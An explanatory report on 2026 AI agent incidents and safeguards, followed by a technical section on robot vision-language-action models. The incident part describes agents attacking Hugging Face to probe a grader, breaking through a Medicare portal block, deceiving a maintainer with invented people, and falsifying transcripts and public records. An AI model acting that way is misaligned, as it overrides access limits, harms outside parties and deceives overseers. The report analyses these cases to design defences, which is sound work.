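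Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised it was outside their task. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up their message board, but they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. The researchers conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report describes a search for solutions. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built the transcript check that the agents were trying to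 fool.

The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say such agents are often unreliable. Their account of the motives of the agents in the transcripts is therefore less certain than their count of the messages.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store and took the store offline. Testing resumed on 7 July with some flaws fixed, and the agents soon found another flaw.

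### The Medicare portal

The Medicare incident began in June 2026, when OpenAI asked an agent to find information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, the agent tried a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. When it was denied access to some information on the portal, the agent found a way around the block, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

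The agent treated a refusal as a technical obstacle. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and Australian ministers described the impact as minor.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in November to reconstruct the delay that followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not notify the agency responsible until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

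### Nineteen actions in AISI's tests

Also in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
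| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt was only part of the cause. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or act against outsiders.

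In the table, 21% of Mythos 5 runs were affected, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol runs. This is weak evidence that Mythos 5 is much more likely to act this way, because the runs influenced one another. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### What the tests say about ordinary use

AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The public cannot use the models in that configuration. The tests therefore don't measure how often agents deceive strangers in ordinary work, but they show that a capable agent may do so to complete a task, without being told to. AISI is also unsure whether the agents thought the people they contacted were real or part of the exercise.

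OpenAI's test also lacked the company's usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and harness of the company's commercial products. This result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI itself and covers one kind of task. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave some unauthorised actions when an agent runs many times. If an agent overstepped in one run in ten without safeguards (an invented rate), that reduction would still leave ten such runs in every 10,000.

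Some of the causes are common in offices, such as missing files, broken tools, and forms that lack a needed field. The Medicare agent was not given a hacking task, although it too ran without the safeguards that public models usually have.

The case closest to everyday work comes from a limited internal rollout of another OpenAI model. IT Brief New Zealand reports that earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways past it. OpenAI withdrew access, trained the model further on long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring, then restored access with restrictions. The report is evidence that the behaviour occurs outside hacking tests. OpenAI was watching this rollout closely, and an ordinary firm might not notice such behaviour.

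### Permissions for the stock-and-transport agent

The repair firm can tell its agent to stay within bounds, but it also needs limits that hold when the model ignores the instruction. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its job requires. For the bearing, they might look like this:

| Action | What the agent may do | Limit enforced by other software |
|---|---|---|
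| Search stock | Read quantities and locations | No access to customers' prices |
| Reserve a part | Reserve one bearing for this job | Reservation expires on Wednesday evening |
| Book transport | Use approved haulage companies | £250 per job and £2,000 per day |
| Pay an invoice | Pay for a booking it has made | One payment per booking |
| Email the customer | Write to the address in the job record | No other recipients |
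| Cancel other reservations | Nothing | Only an employee can do this |
| Change permissions or logs | Nothing | Only an administrator can do this |

With these permissions, the agent cannot take another customer's bearing, even if it decides its own job is more urgent. The stock server has to enforce this for each reservation, because a general permission to reserve parts would also cover the other customer's bearing.

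Least privilege fails when a permission allows more than its designers realised. OpenAI's agents had permission to install software packages. Wijk and colleagues found that this permission also let them create folders in the shared store, and the agents wrote messages in the folder names. Similarly, if the repair firm's agent had permission to add a note to a stock record, it could leave text for every other agent that reads the record.

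#### Short-lived credentials

The firm can issue a credential that works for 15 minutes and only for this job. If the credential leaks, an outsider has far less time to use it than with a password that works for 90 days. The agent can still misuse it during those 15 minutes, and software that renews credentials automatically may keep renewing a misbehaving agent's access all day, so the firm needs a way to stop renewals.

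Restricting an agent's own credentials does not stop it from finding other credentials. Before the Hugging Face attack, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. If those credentials had expired quickly, they would probably have been useless.

#### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The repair firm's agent needs only the stock server, the approved haulage companies and the mail system, so the sandbox can block everything else.

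Any connection that a sandbox permits can give a model a way out. OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct access to the internet but allowed access to the package store, which could itself reach the internet. Configuration errors can also expose a model to the internet. OpenAI's account of outside evaluations describes one such error, in a separate test by the security company Irregular, that connected supposedly isolated models to the internet. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network control around high-risk work, so that a single mistake or flaw should not be enough to give a model access.

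#### Caps on money and time

A limit of £250 per job would stop the agent from chartering a plane to deliver the bearing, but the agent could still make 40 needless bookings at £240 each. Those would cost £9,600, so the firm also needs the daily limit. The payment system should enforce both limits and update the running total in the same step as each payment. Otherwise two agents could both see the same £200 left and both spend it.

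Limits on running time may help too. OpenAI found that the longer agents could work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board. But a time limit will also cut off some legitimate work, and an agent that stops halfway may leave a bearing reserved with no lorry to collect it.

#### Dry runs and reversible operations

In a dry run, software calculates what an action would change without carrying it out. The agent could submit its plan and get back "reserve one bearing from bin 12, book delivery for Wednesday 09:30, cost £180". An employee or a program can compare this with the customer's request. By the time the agent carries out the plan, someone else may have taken the bearing or the price may have risen, so the system should check the details again and reject the action if they no longer match. Some outside services don't offer dry runs.

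The firm can also have the agent take actions that can be undone. The agent can reserve a part before buying it, save an email as a draft, and mark a record as deleted while the database keeps a copy. These protections have time limits. For example, cancelling a booking may be free until the lorry leaves and cost the full price afterwards. The agent must also be unable to erase the copies, because the power to revise a record can help it hide what it did. In AISI's worst case, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

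### Human approval

Approval works best when the reviewer has the time and knowledge to judge the request. The maintainer in AISI's tests had both and refused the malicious code despite pressure from the fake accounts. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and the outcome depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

Frequent requests erode that vigilance. Suppose the repair firm handles 40 jobs a day and its agent asks for approval six times per job. At 20 seconds each, the 240 requests take an employee 80 minutes a day. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the employee sees one about every four days. By then, many people would be clicking "approve" without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

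The firm can reduce the number of requests by letting the agent act alone within the limits in the table. An employee would approve only exceptions, such as a new haulage company or a booking above £250. If one job in ten is an exception, the employee sees four requests a day and can read them properly. The firm then depends on having set the limits well, because nobody reviews a harmful action that falls within them.

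A second model can also screen requests. OpenAI's coding product Codex has a mode in which another model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested, but OpenAI already knew those runs were bad. A firm would also need to know how often the reviewer stops harmless actions, because too many false alarms bring the fatigue back.

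Even a careful expert can make the wrong decision. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June found the message board but still let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed the default for serious alerts, and now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Logs

A log lets the firm work out what damage an action did and sometimes repair it, although it does not prevent the action. The agent should not write the only copy. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, where agents had made it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The repair firm can protect itself by comparing the agent's transcript with records from the stock server, the payment system and the haulage company.

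Someone also has to read the logs in time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach about eight weeks late, in a review of billions of past runs, and the Australian government had not detected it. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Accountability when agents delegate

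Suppose the haulage company's agent passes the booking to a subcontractor's agent, which orders an express van for £900. To find out what went wrong, the companies have to know who allowed each step. If every agent logs in with one company account, the records will show only the company's name. Each agent should therefore have its own identity, and each request should also identify the person or company it acts for. The repair firm's log entry might look like this:

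```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:42:08Z",
  "job": "731",
  "on_behalf_of": "employee-14",
  "agent": "repair-desk",
  "model_version": "...",
  "action": "book_transport",
  "authority": {"max_cost": "250.00", "currency": "GBP", "may_subcontract": false},
  "approved_by": null,
  "sent_to": "haulage-booking-agent",
  "task_id": "task-318",
  "outcome": "HB-5521"
}
```

An agent that passes on work should pass on no more authority than it received. If the haulage company's agent received permission to spend £250, it cannot give a subcontractor permission to spend £900. When a request for approval goes back up the chain, the employee should see the original job, the exact action and the extra cost, because a message reading only "additional authorisation required" doesn't give them enough information to decide. The approval should cover only that action.

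Investigators need more than the chain of permissions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants them to answer, including which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. The repair firm could not see an outside agent's reasoning through A2A, so it would need the haulage company's cooperation to learn it.

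The law is less settled. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but computer-crime laws often depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break into the portal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Without an investigation, the incident is a poor test of the existing rules.

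On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the breach. It plans a regulator with powers to penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that the review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that develops a model that does harm and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. These are still plans, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no duty to report.

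The proposed offence concerns developers of models, not a repair firm and a haulage company that only use them. Those companies should agree in their contract how much each agent may spend, whether it may subcontract and who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. They can tell from the log which agent ordered the £900 van, but without such a contract they may need a court to decide who pays for it.

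## How vision-language-action models produce movement

The warehouse arm must get the bearing out of bin 12 before the lorry arrives, or the booking is useless. The arm's policy, π(Aₜ | oₜ), maps the observation oₜ (camera images, instruction and joint angles) to a chunk Aₜ of H future actions.

The policy is a probability distribution over chunks of actions, because several movements can suit the same image. A vision-language-action model (VLA) gets most of this policy from a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. Developers then train the VLA on recordings of robots.

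According to Kadam and Parsa, predicting actions in chunks reduces compounding error. Every prediction is slightly off, so the arm moves to a position a little unlike those in the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. At 50 commands per second, a 20-second pick takes 1,000 commands, but a robot that carries out 25 actions from each chunk needs only 40 predictions.

### From camera image to joint command

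*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. Most of the parameters belong to a vision-language model, and 860 million belong to an "action expert", a smaller network that generates movement.

To pick up the bearing, the model would first need images. π0.7 accepts up to four camera views, including one from each wrist, and up to six earlier frames per view, taken one second apart. The earlier frames could help when the gripper hides the bearing. A vision encoder turns the images into vectors that the language model can process alongside words.

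The model also gets a text prompt, which for this job might be "Task: pick up the bearing. Subtask: reach into bin 12. Speed: 1000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false. Control Mode: joint." The speed is the expected length of the whole task in time steps, and the quality score runs from 1 to 5.

The action expert starts with 50 vectors of random numbers and turns them into a chunk of 50 actions in five passes. For an arm with six joints and a gripper, each action contains seven numbers, so the chunk contains 350. At 50 hertz, the chunk covers one second of movement.

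The model outputs target positions for the joints in joint mode, or for the gripper in end-effector mode. In end-effector mode, a calculation called inverse kinematics then finds joint angles that would put the gripper at its target. In both modes, a simple controller compares each joint's target with its measured angle and drives the motor to reduce the difference.

The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 actions before switching to a new chunk based on newer images. If the bearing rolls, the model can adjust for it in the next chunk.

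### Actions as tokens

OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, outputs actions as tokens, as RT-2 does. It divides the range of each number in an action into 256 bins and uses one token for each bin. If the gripper can move up to 10 cm along one axis, each bin is about 0.4 mm wide, and rounding to the middle of a bin adds an error of at most 0.2 mm, which is small enough for grasping a bearing. The language model needs no new parts because it produces these tokens in the same way as words.

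Speed is a bigger problem, because the model produces tokens one after another. Each action takes seven numbers, one token each, so 50 actions per second would require 350 tokens per second. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, produces about six actions per second on a powerful desktop graphics card. That is 42 tokens per second, about an eighth of what the arm would need.

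Small time steps also make the tokens less informative. A gripper that moves at 1 cm per second covers 0.2 mm in a fiftieth of a second, which is half a bin. Many successive actions therefore get the same token, so a model can predict most of them by repeating the last one.

FAST, a method from 2025, compresses the whole chunk of actions before turning it into tokens. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG images, to rewrite a series of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves, each with a coefficient that gives its size. Smooth movements consist mostly of slow waves, so most of the coefficients for fast waves are close to zero.

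Suppose the gripper's next four positions are 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm. The transform turns them into 5.00, −2.23, 0.00 and −0.16, which round to 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the transform gives 1.2, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.8 mm. The two nonzero numbers describe the four positions fairly well, and the saving is larger for a smooth chunk of 50 positions. Finer rounding would reduce the error but leave more numbers to encode.

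According to Kadam and Parsa, models that output FAST tokens one at a time matched the performance of models that generate continuous actions and trained up to five times faster. The robot still has to wait for each token. π0.7 uses FAST tokens to train its vision-language model but generates the arm's movements by another method.

### Flow matching

Physical Intelligence began using flow matching in its robots with its first model, π0. The network learns to turn random noise into a chunk of 50 actions, generated all at once. *π0* (2024) describes the method as precise and well suited to fast, dexterous tasks.

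Training starts with a real chunk A from a recording and a chunk of random noise ε of the same size. The training software picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real chunk. The network v reads the mixture, the value of τ and the observation, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real chunk by minimising

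‖v(A^τ, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

When the robot is running, there is no real chunk. The software draws fresh noise and moves it a short way in the predicted direction, then repeats this until τ reaches 1:

A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ · v(A^τ, o, τ)

With five equal steps, δ is 0.2. Some papers reverse the direction of τ, so τ = 1 is noise, but the method is the same.

#### Two ways around an obstacle

Suppose a post stands between the gripper and the bearing. In half of the recordings the operator steered 10 cm to the left of it, and in the other half 10 cm to the right. A network trained to output the path directly, with squared error as its loss, will output the average of the two paths, which hits the post. Training favours this path because its squared error is always 100, while the error for the right-hand path is 0 half the time and 400 the other half, or 200 on average.

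Flow matching also minimises a squared error, so it also averages, but only over the paths that could have produced the current mixture. As τ rises, the mixture contains more information about which path produced it.

The mathematics is simple if a single number x describes the path, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best possible prediction is then

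v(x, τ) = [tanh(xτ / (1 − τ)²) − x] / (1 − τ)

The tanh term is the average path given x. It is 0 at the start, when either side is equally likely, and approaches +1 or −1 as τ grows. With noise that happens to start at 0.5, five steps give:

| τ | x | Average path given x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | |

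At first x drifts towards the post, but then it moves to the right-hand path. Starting at −0.5 would lead to the left-hand path instead. The random noise therefore determines the side, and repeated attempts would use both. A starting point very close to the middle can still fail when there are few steps. For example, five steps from 0.01 end at about 0.3, which is too close to the post. More steps make such failures rarer but take longer.

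A real chunk contains hundreds of numbers, which together have to describe one coherent movement. If the network generated each action separately, the first ten could move the robot left and the next ten could move it right. In π0, every action in the chunk can therefore influence every other one while the network removes the noise.

Tokens also avoid the averaging problem, since a model can give half the probability to a bin on the left and half to one on the right. Averaging does little harm when the recordings show only one way to do a task. OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 method for adapting OpenVLA, predicts the numbers directly, without noise or tokens, and raised the model's throughput 26-fold. Kadam and Parsa consider this approach well suited to narrow fine-tuning, which could include training an arm to pick the same parts from the same containers all day.

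### Why a robot may ignore its instructions

A recording of one pick may contain 500 images and 500 actions but only one instruction. If the operator always took a bearing from bin 12, a network can predict the movements from the images alone. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a visual shortcut. The shortcut fails when someone asks for the tube of grease in the same bin.

An action expert that starts with random weights is prone to this shortcut. During joint training, its errors also change the vision-language model and can damage what that model learned from the web. A technique called knowledge insulation blocks these changes. In π0.7, the action expert can use the vision-language model's internal features, but its training signal doesn't reach that model, which learns from FAST tokens instead.

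Xu and colleagues first trained the action expert on images and actions with the language hidden, then added the instructions and trained the whole model. In a simulated pick-and-place test with unfamiliar objects, their design succeeded 56% of the time after ordinary joint training, 58% with knowledge insulation alone and 84% with the extra first stage. With unfamiliar containers, knowledge insulation alone lowered success from 66% to 40%, while the extra stage raised it to 92%. The test covers only simple tasks, but it suggests that protecting the vision-language model is not enough if the action expert has learned not to use it.

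Ai and colleagues tested the shortcut on real robots by reversing familiar tasks. In their training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. It had more trouble moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of another familiar task, and succeeded only with "subgoal images". These are pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which a separate model generates from the instruction and the current view.

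### Where the training data comes from

Most robot training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while software records the images and commands. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time, so developers add cheaper sources:

| Source | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled robot recordings | Open X-Embodiment, with over a million recordings from 22 types of robot | Robots differ in shape and in the commands they use |
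| Web images and text | Captions, questions about pictures | No movements |
| Human video | 20,000 hours for GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model | No robot commands |
| Simulation | 7.2 million recordings for Qwen-VLA | Contact and appearance differ from reality |
| The robot's own attempts | π0.7 | Many attempts are slow or fail |

To train one model on several robots, developers have to indicate which robot it is controlling. Some put this information in the text prompt, and others have the model learn a separate marker for each dataset. In tests of Qwen-VLA, training on several robot types together caused no significant loss on two benchmarks compared with training on them separately.

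Training a robot model on video without recorded commands takes an extra step. In one approach, a network compares two frames and summarises the change between them in a short code called a latent action. The robot model learns to predict these codes from large amounts of video. A small decoder, trained on a little robot data, then translates the codes into commands. Developers can also generate the video. Kadam and Parsa describe DreamGen, which used a video model to create artificial robot recordings. A humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours from these recordings, although people had teleoperated it for only one task.

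#### Which data helped

Researchers find out what a type of data contributes by retraining the model without it. Physical Intelligence did this with its 2025 model, π0.5, and found that data from other robots and other environments was important for work in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects that were missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. This suggests that web data could help the warehouse arm recognise an unusual part but do little to improve its grip.

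The variety of a robot model's training data often matters more than the amount. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. Although both had the same amount of data, the first did much worse on short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected recordings. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a different kind of robot model. That model averaged 33% progress on simple pick-and-place tasks when trained on 500 hours of repetitive recordings, and 50% when trained on 500 hours of varied ones.

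More training data also helps. LingBot-VLA, a 2026 model, improved steadily as its developers increased its training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Models from different companies are harder to compare because they usually differ in data, architecture and training method all at once. SimVLA, a small model with a standardised training method, matched far larger ones, and its developers argue that many gains credited to new designs may come from differences in training.

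### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Imitation limits a robot to roughly the skill and speed of its operators. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, a reinforcement learning method that also uses the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts who take over when it goes wrong.

RECAP first trains a value function, a network that estimates how well an attempt is going. Suppose it estimates that the arm needs another 20 seconds to pack the bearing. Two seconds later, after a good grasp, the estimate is 14 seconds instead of the expected 18, so the grasp saved four seconds. This difference between the actual and expected outcome is called the advantage. A clumsy grasp that left 25 seconds to go would have a negative advantage.

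The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, with the advantage as an extra input, and learns what each kind looks like. At run time, the software sets that input to indicate a good action. The developers can use every recording, and they don't have to write a rule for what counts as a good grasp.

Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train a model called π*0.6 to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, throughput more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half, according to Kadam and Parsa. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability. If the robot had failed a hypothetical 20% of the time before, halving that rate would increase its successes by only an eighth, so most of the gain in throughput would have to come from working faster.

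π0.7 reuses this experience in a simpler way. Its training data includes attempts by earlier models, among them π*0.6 during its reinforcement learning. Labels in the prompt describe each attempt's speed and quality and mark segments with mistakes. Flow matching alone would not solve the problem of mixed quality, because a model that faithfully reproduces its training data also reproduces the clumsy attempts. With the labels, an operator can ask for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

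Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. They sorted human recordings by speed and quality and trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Models with labels kept improving as weaker recordings were added, while models without labels could get worse. π0.7 also did worse on the espresso, laundry and box tasks when the researchers removed either the labels or the robots' own attempts. The full version roughly matched the separate π*0.6 specialists on these tasks and beat them on throughput in box building and the more varied laundry task. The company ran these tests itself, and other laboratories don't have the data to repeat them.

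### From RT-2 to π0.7

Most results from before 2026 are now history, but they show which problem each design solved:

| Model | Date | Output | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | July 2023 | Tokens | Applied knowledge from the web to robot control |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | Tokens | Open model trained on 970,000 recordings |
| π0 | October 2024 | Flow matching | Dexterous control, with about 10,000 hours of data |
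| π0.5 | April 2025 | Text subtask, then flow matching | Cleaned homes absent from its training data |
| π*0.6 | November 2025 | Text subtask, then flow matching | Learned from its own attempts |
| π0.7 | April 2026 | Flow matching | Used richer prompts and mixed-quality data |

RT-2's largest version had 55 billion parameters. OpenVLA outperformed a related model of that size with about an eighth as many parameters, and most VLAs since 2025 have had between 3 and 7 billion.

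Ai and colleagues recorded most of their laundry-folding data for π0.7 with light two-armed robots and none with a much heavier pair of industrial arms. π0.7 still folded T-shirts with the heavy arms in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. The model approached the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms, whereas operators of the light robots had usually tilted the gripper.

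A person can also guide π0.7 through an unfamiliar task step by step. Asking it to cook a sweet potato did not work, but it loaded one into an air fryer when given instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the recorded instructions to train a second model to give such instructions automatically.

π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at familiar tasks, but in only 60 to 80% when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell which tasks are truly new, because their dataset is so large that it may contain similar movements under other names. The repair firm should therefore expect more failed grasps when it starts to stock an unfamiliar part, even if the arm handles bearings well.

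### World-action models

A VLA's vision-language model has learned mostly from still images and text. It may recognise a bearing without having learned how one rolls. World-action models start from a model that generates video, and they predict future images together with actions. Ye and colleagues split this prediction into two parts:

p(future images, actions | past images) = p(future images | past images) × p(actions | past and future images)

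The model also takes the instruction and the robot's joint angles as inputs. The first part of the task is to generate images of the gripper closing around the bearing. The second, called inverse dynamics, is to work out which commands would produce those images. The video model has already learned much of the first part from the web, so it needs the robot data mainly to learn the second.

Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA built DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters that generates video and actions in one network. It uses flow matching to remove noise from both together. After each chunk, the software replaces the generated images with real ones from the cameras, so errors in the video don't build up.

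The researchers compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. The VLAs had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data, and all three models then trained on the same recordings. The table shows DreamZero's results beside those of the better VLA:

| Test | DreamZero | Better VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot robot, familiar tasks in new places (average progress) | 62.2% | 27.4% |
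| AgiBot robot, new tasks (average progress) | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks (average progress) | 49% | 33% |
| Franka arm, new tasks (fully completed) | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Average progress gives credit for partly finished tasks, so it makes all the models look more useful than they are. On the Franka arm, DreamZero's 22.5% means it completed the task in 9 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 for the better VLA. After further training on single tasks, DreamZero was clearly better at packing fruit but about equal at folding shirts and clearing tables.

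Size alone does not explain DreamZero's lead. The researchers also built a VLA with 14 billion parameters and trained it on the same varied recordings, with no earlier robot training. It made no progress on simple pick-and-place tasks. However, DreamZero differed from the VLAs both in what it had learned before robot training and in what it predicted while running.

#### Does predicting the future help?

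Some newer world-action models learn to predict video during training but skip this step when the robot is running, because generating images is slow. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, tested whether skipping it hurts performance. They trained two models with the same video model, data and training budget, but only one model's action expert had access to the predicted future. On familiar tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the two scored almost the same, at 97.8% and 96.9%.

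They differed much more when conditions changed. The researchers also tested a third design, Simple-WAM, which gives the video network pure noise in place of the future images and runs it only once. It never generates a clear picture of the future, but the action expert can read the network's internal features from that single pass:

| | Full video prediction | No prediction at run time | One pass over noise |
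|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scenes and instructions | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, after training on video of them | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Time per chunk | 287 ms | 62 ms | 75 ms |

Prediction at run time therefore helped with generalisation, but finished images were unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues suggest that full prediction generates flawed images when scenes are altered, and that using noise avoids this problem. Extra computation alone does not explain the benefit, because when they replaced the noise with zeros in one group of tasks, success on new tasks after video training fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. The video network could use noise as an input because it had learned to process noisy images.

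This finding seems to conflict with results from DreamZero, whose failures came mostly from errors in the generated video. When Ye and colleagues cut its denoising from four steps to one, progress at clearing tables fell from 83% to 52%. But they cut the steps for both video and actions, whereas Zhou and colleagues cut only the video steps and kept ten for the actions. A version of DreamZero trained to predict clean actions from noisy video reached 74% with a single step, which fits the newer finding.

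World-action models have their largest advantage in the last of the four success rates because they can learn a new task from video that contains no robot commands, provided that the action expert can use the prediction. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this on a real two-armed robot, where Simple-WAM completed a new sorting task in 2.2% of attempts before it trained on video of the task and 87.8% afterwards. It is less certain that these models can learn from video of people. DreamZero's progress on new tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% after it trained on twelve minutes of human video, but the standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

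World-action models do not always outperform VLAs. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with altered scenes, the VLA π0.5 scored 84.4% and Simple-WAM scored 79.5%. Only π0.5 had large-scale robot training, so extensive robot data may partly compensate for the lack of prediction. With few demonstrations, Simple-WAM did better, scoring 97.2% to π0.5's 91.5%. Zhou and colleagues used a video model with 5 billion parameters and note that the results could differ for larger models or after more robot training.

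Full video prediction also takes a lot of computation. DreamZero initially needed 5.7 seconds to compute a 1.6-second chunk. The team reduced this to 0.15 seconds, but the model needs two of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, while some VLAs run faster on a consumer graphics card. DreamZero's visual memory covers about six seconds, and it struggles with tasks that need sub-centimetre accuracy, such as inserting a key. It might lift the bearing out of the bin, but fitting it onto a shaft would be much harder.

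## How slow models control fast machines

A language model may take several seconds to decide that the arm should fetch the bearing from bin 12. The VLA that moves the arm computes a new chunk of actions a few times a second, while the motors need corrections hundreds of times a second. Robots therefore divide the work into layers, each of which sets a target for the faster layer below:

| Layer | Typical rate | Output |
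|---|---|---|
| Planner | Once a second or less | "Pick up the bearing" |
| VLA | A few chunks a second | Target joint angles for the next second |
| Balance policy, on robots with legs | Up to 1,000 times a second | Motor commands that keep the robot upright |
| Joint controller | Hundreds of times a second or more | Torque for each motor |

### Joint control

A common joint controller calculates the torque τ (the turning force) for each motor as

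τ = Kp(q_d − q) − Kd·q̇

Here q_d is the target angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the joint's turning speed. The first term turns the joint towards its target, and the second slows it down. Engineers choose Kp and Kd to suit the robot.

Suppose Kp is 100 and Kd is 10, in units of newton-metres, radians and seconds. The elbow is at 0.40 radians, its target is 0.50, and it is turning towards the target at 0.5 radians per second. The torque is 100 × 0.10 − 10 × 0.5 = 5 newton-metres. If the elbow is still moving at that speed at 0.48 radians, the torque is 2 − 5 = −3, so the motor brakes before the joint reaches its target.

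This works only if the controller updates the torque often. At 1,000 updates a second, the elbow turns about 0.0005 radians between updates. At five updates a second, the motor would apply the first torque for 0.2 seconds. If the forearm's moment of inertia is 0.5 kg·m², the elbow would reach 0.70 radians, about 11 degrees too far.

The formula also leaves an error when the arm carries a load. Holding 1 kg half a metre from the elbow takes about 4.9 newton-metres of torque, which the controller produces only when the joint is 0.049 radians below its target. The gripper would therefore sag about 2.5 cm. Many controllers add a term that cancels the known weight, but an unexpectedly heavy part still makes the arm sag. A higher Kp reduces the sag but also makes the arm push harder against anything that blocks it.

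### Balance and walking

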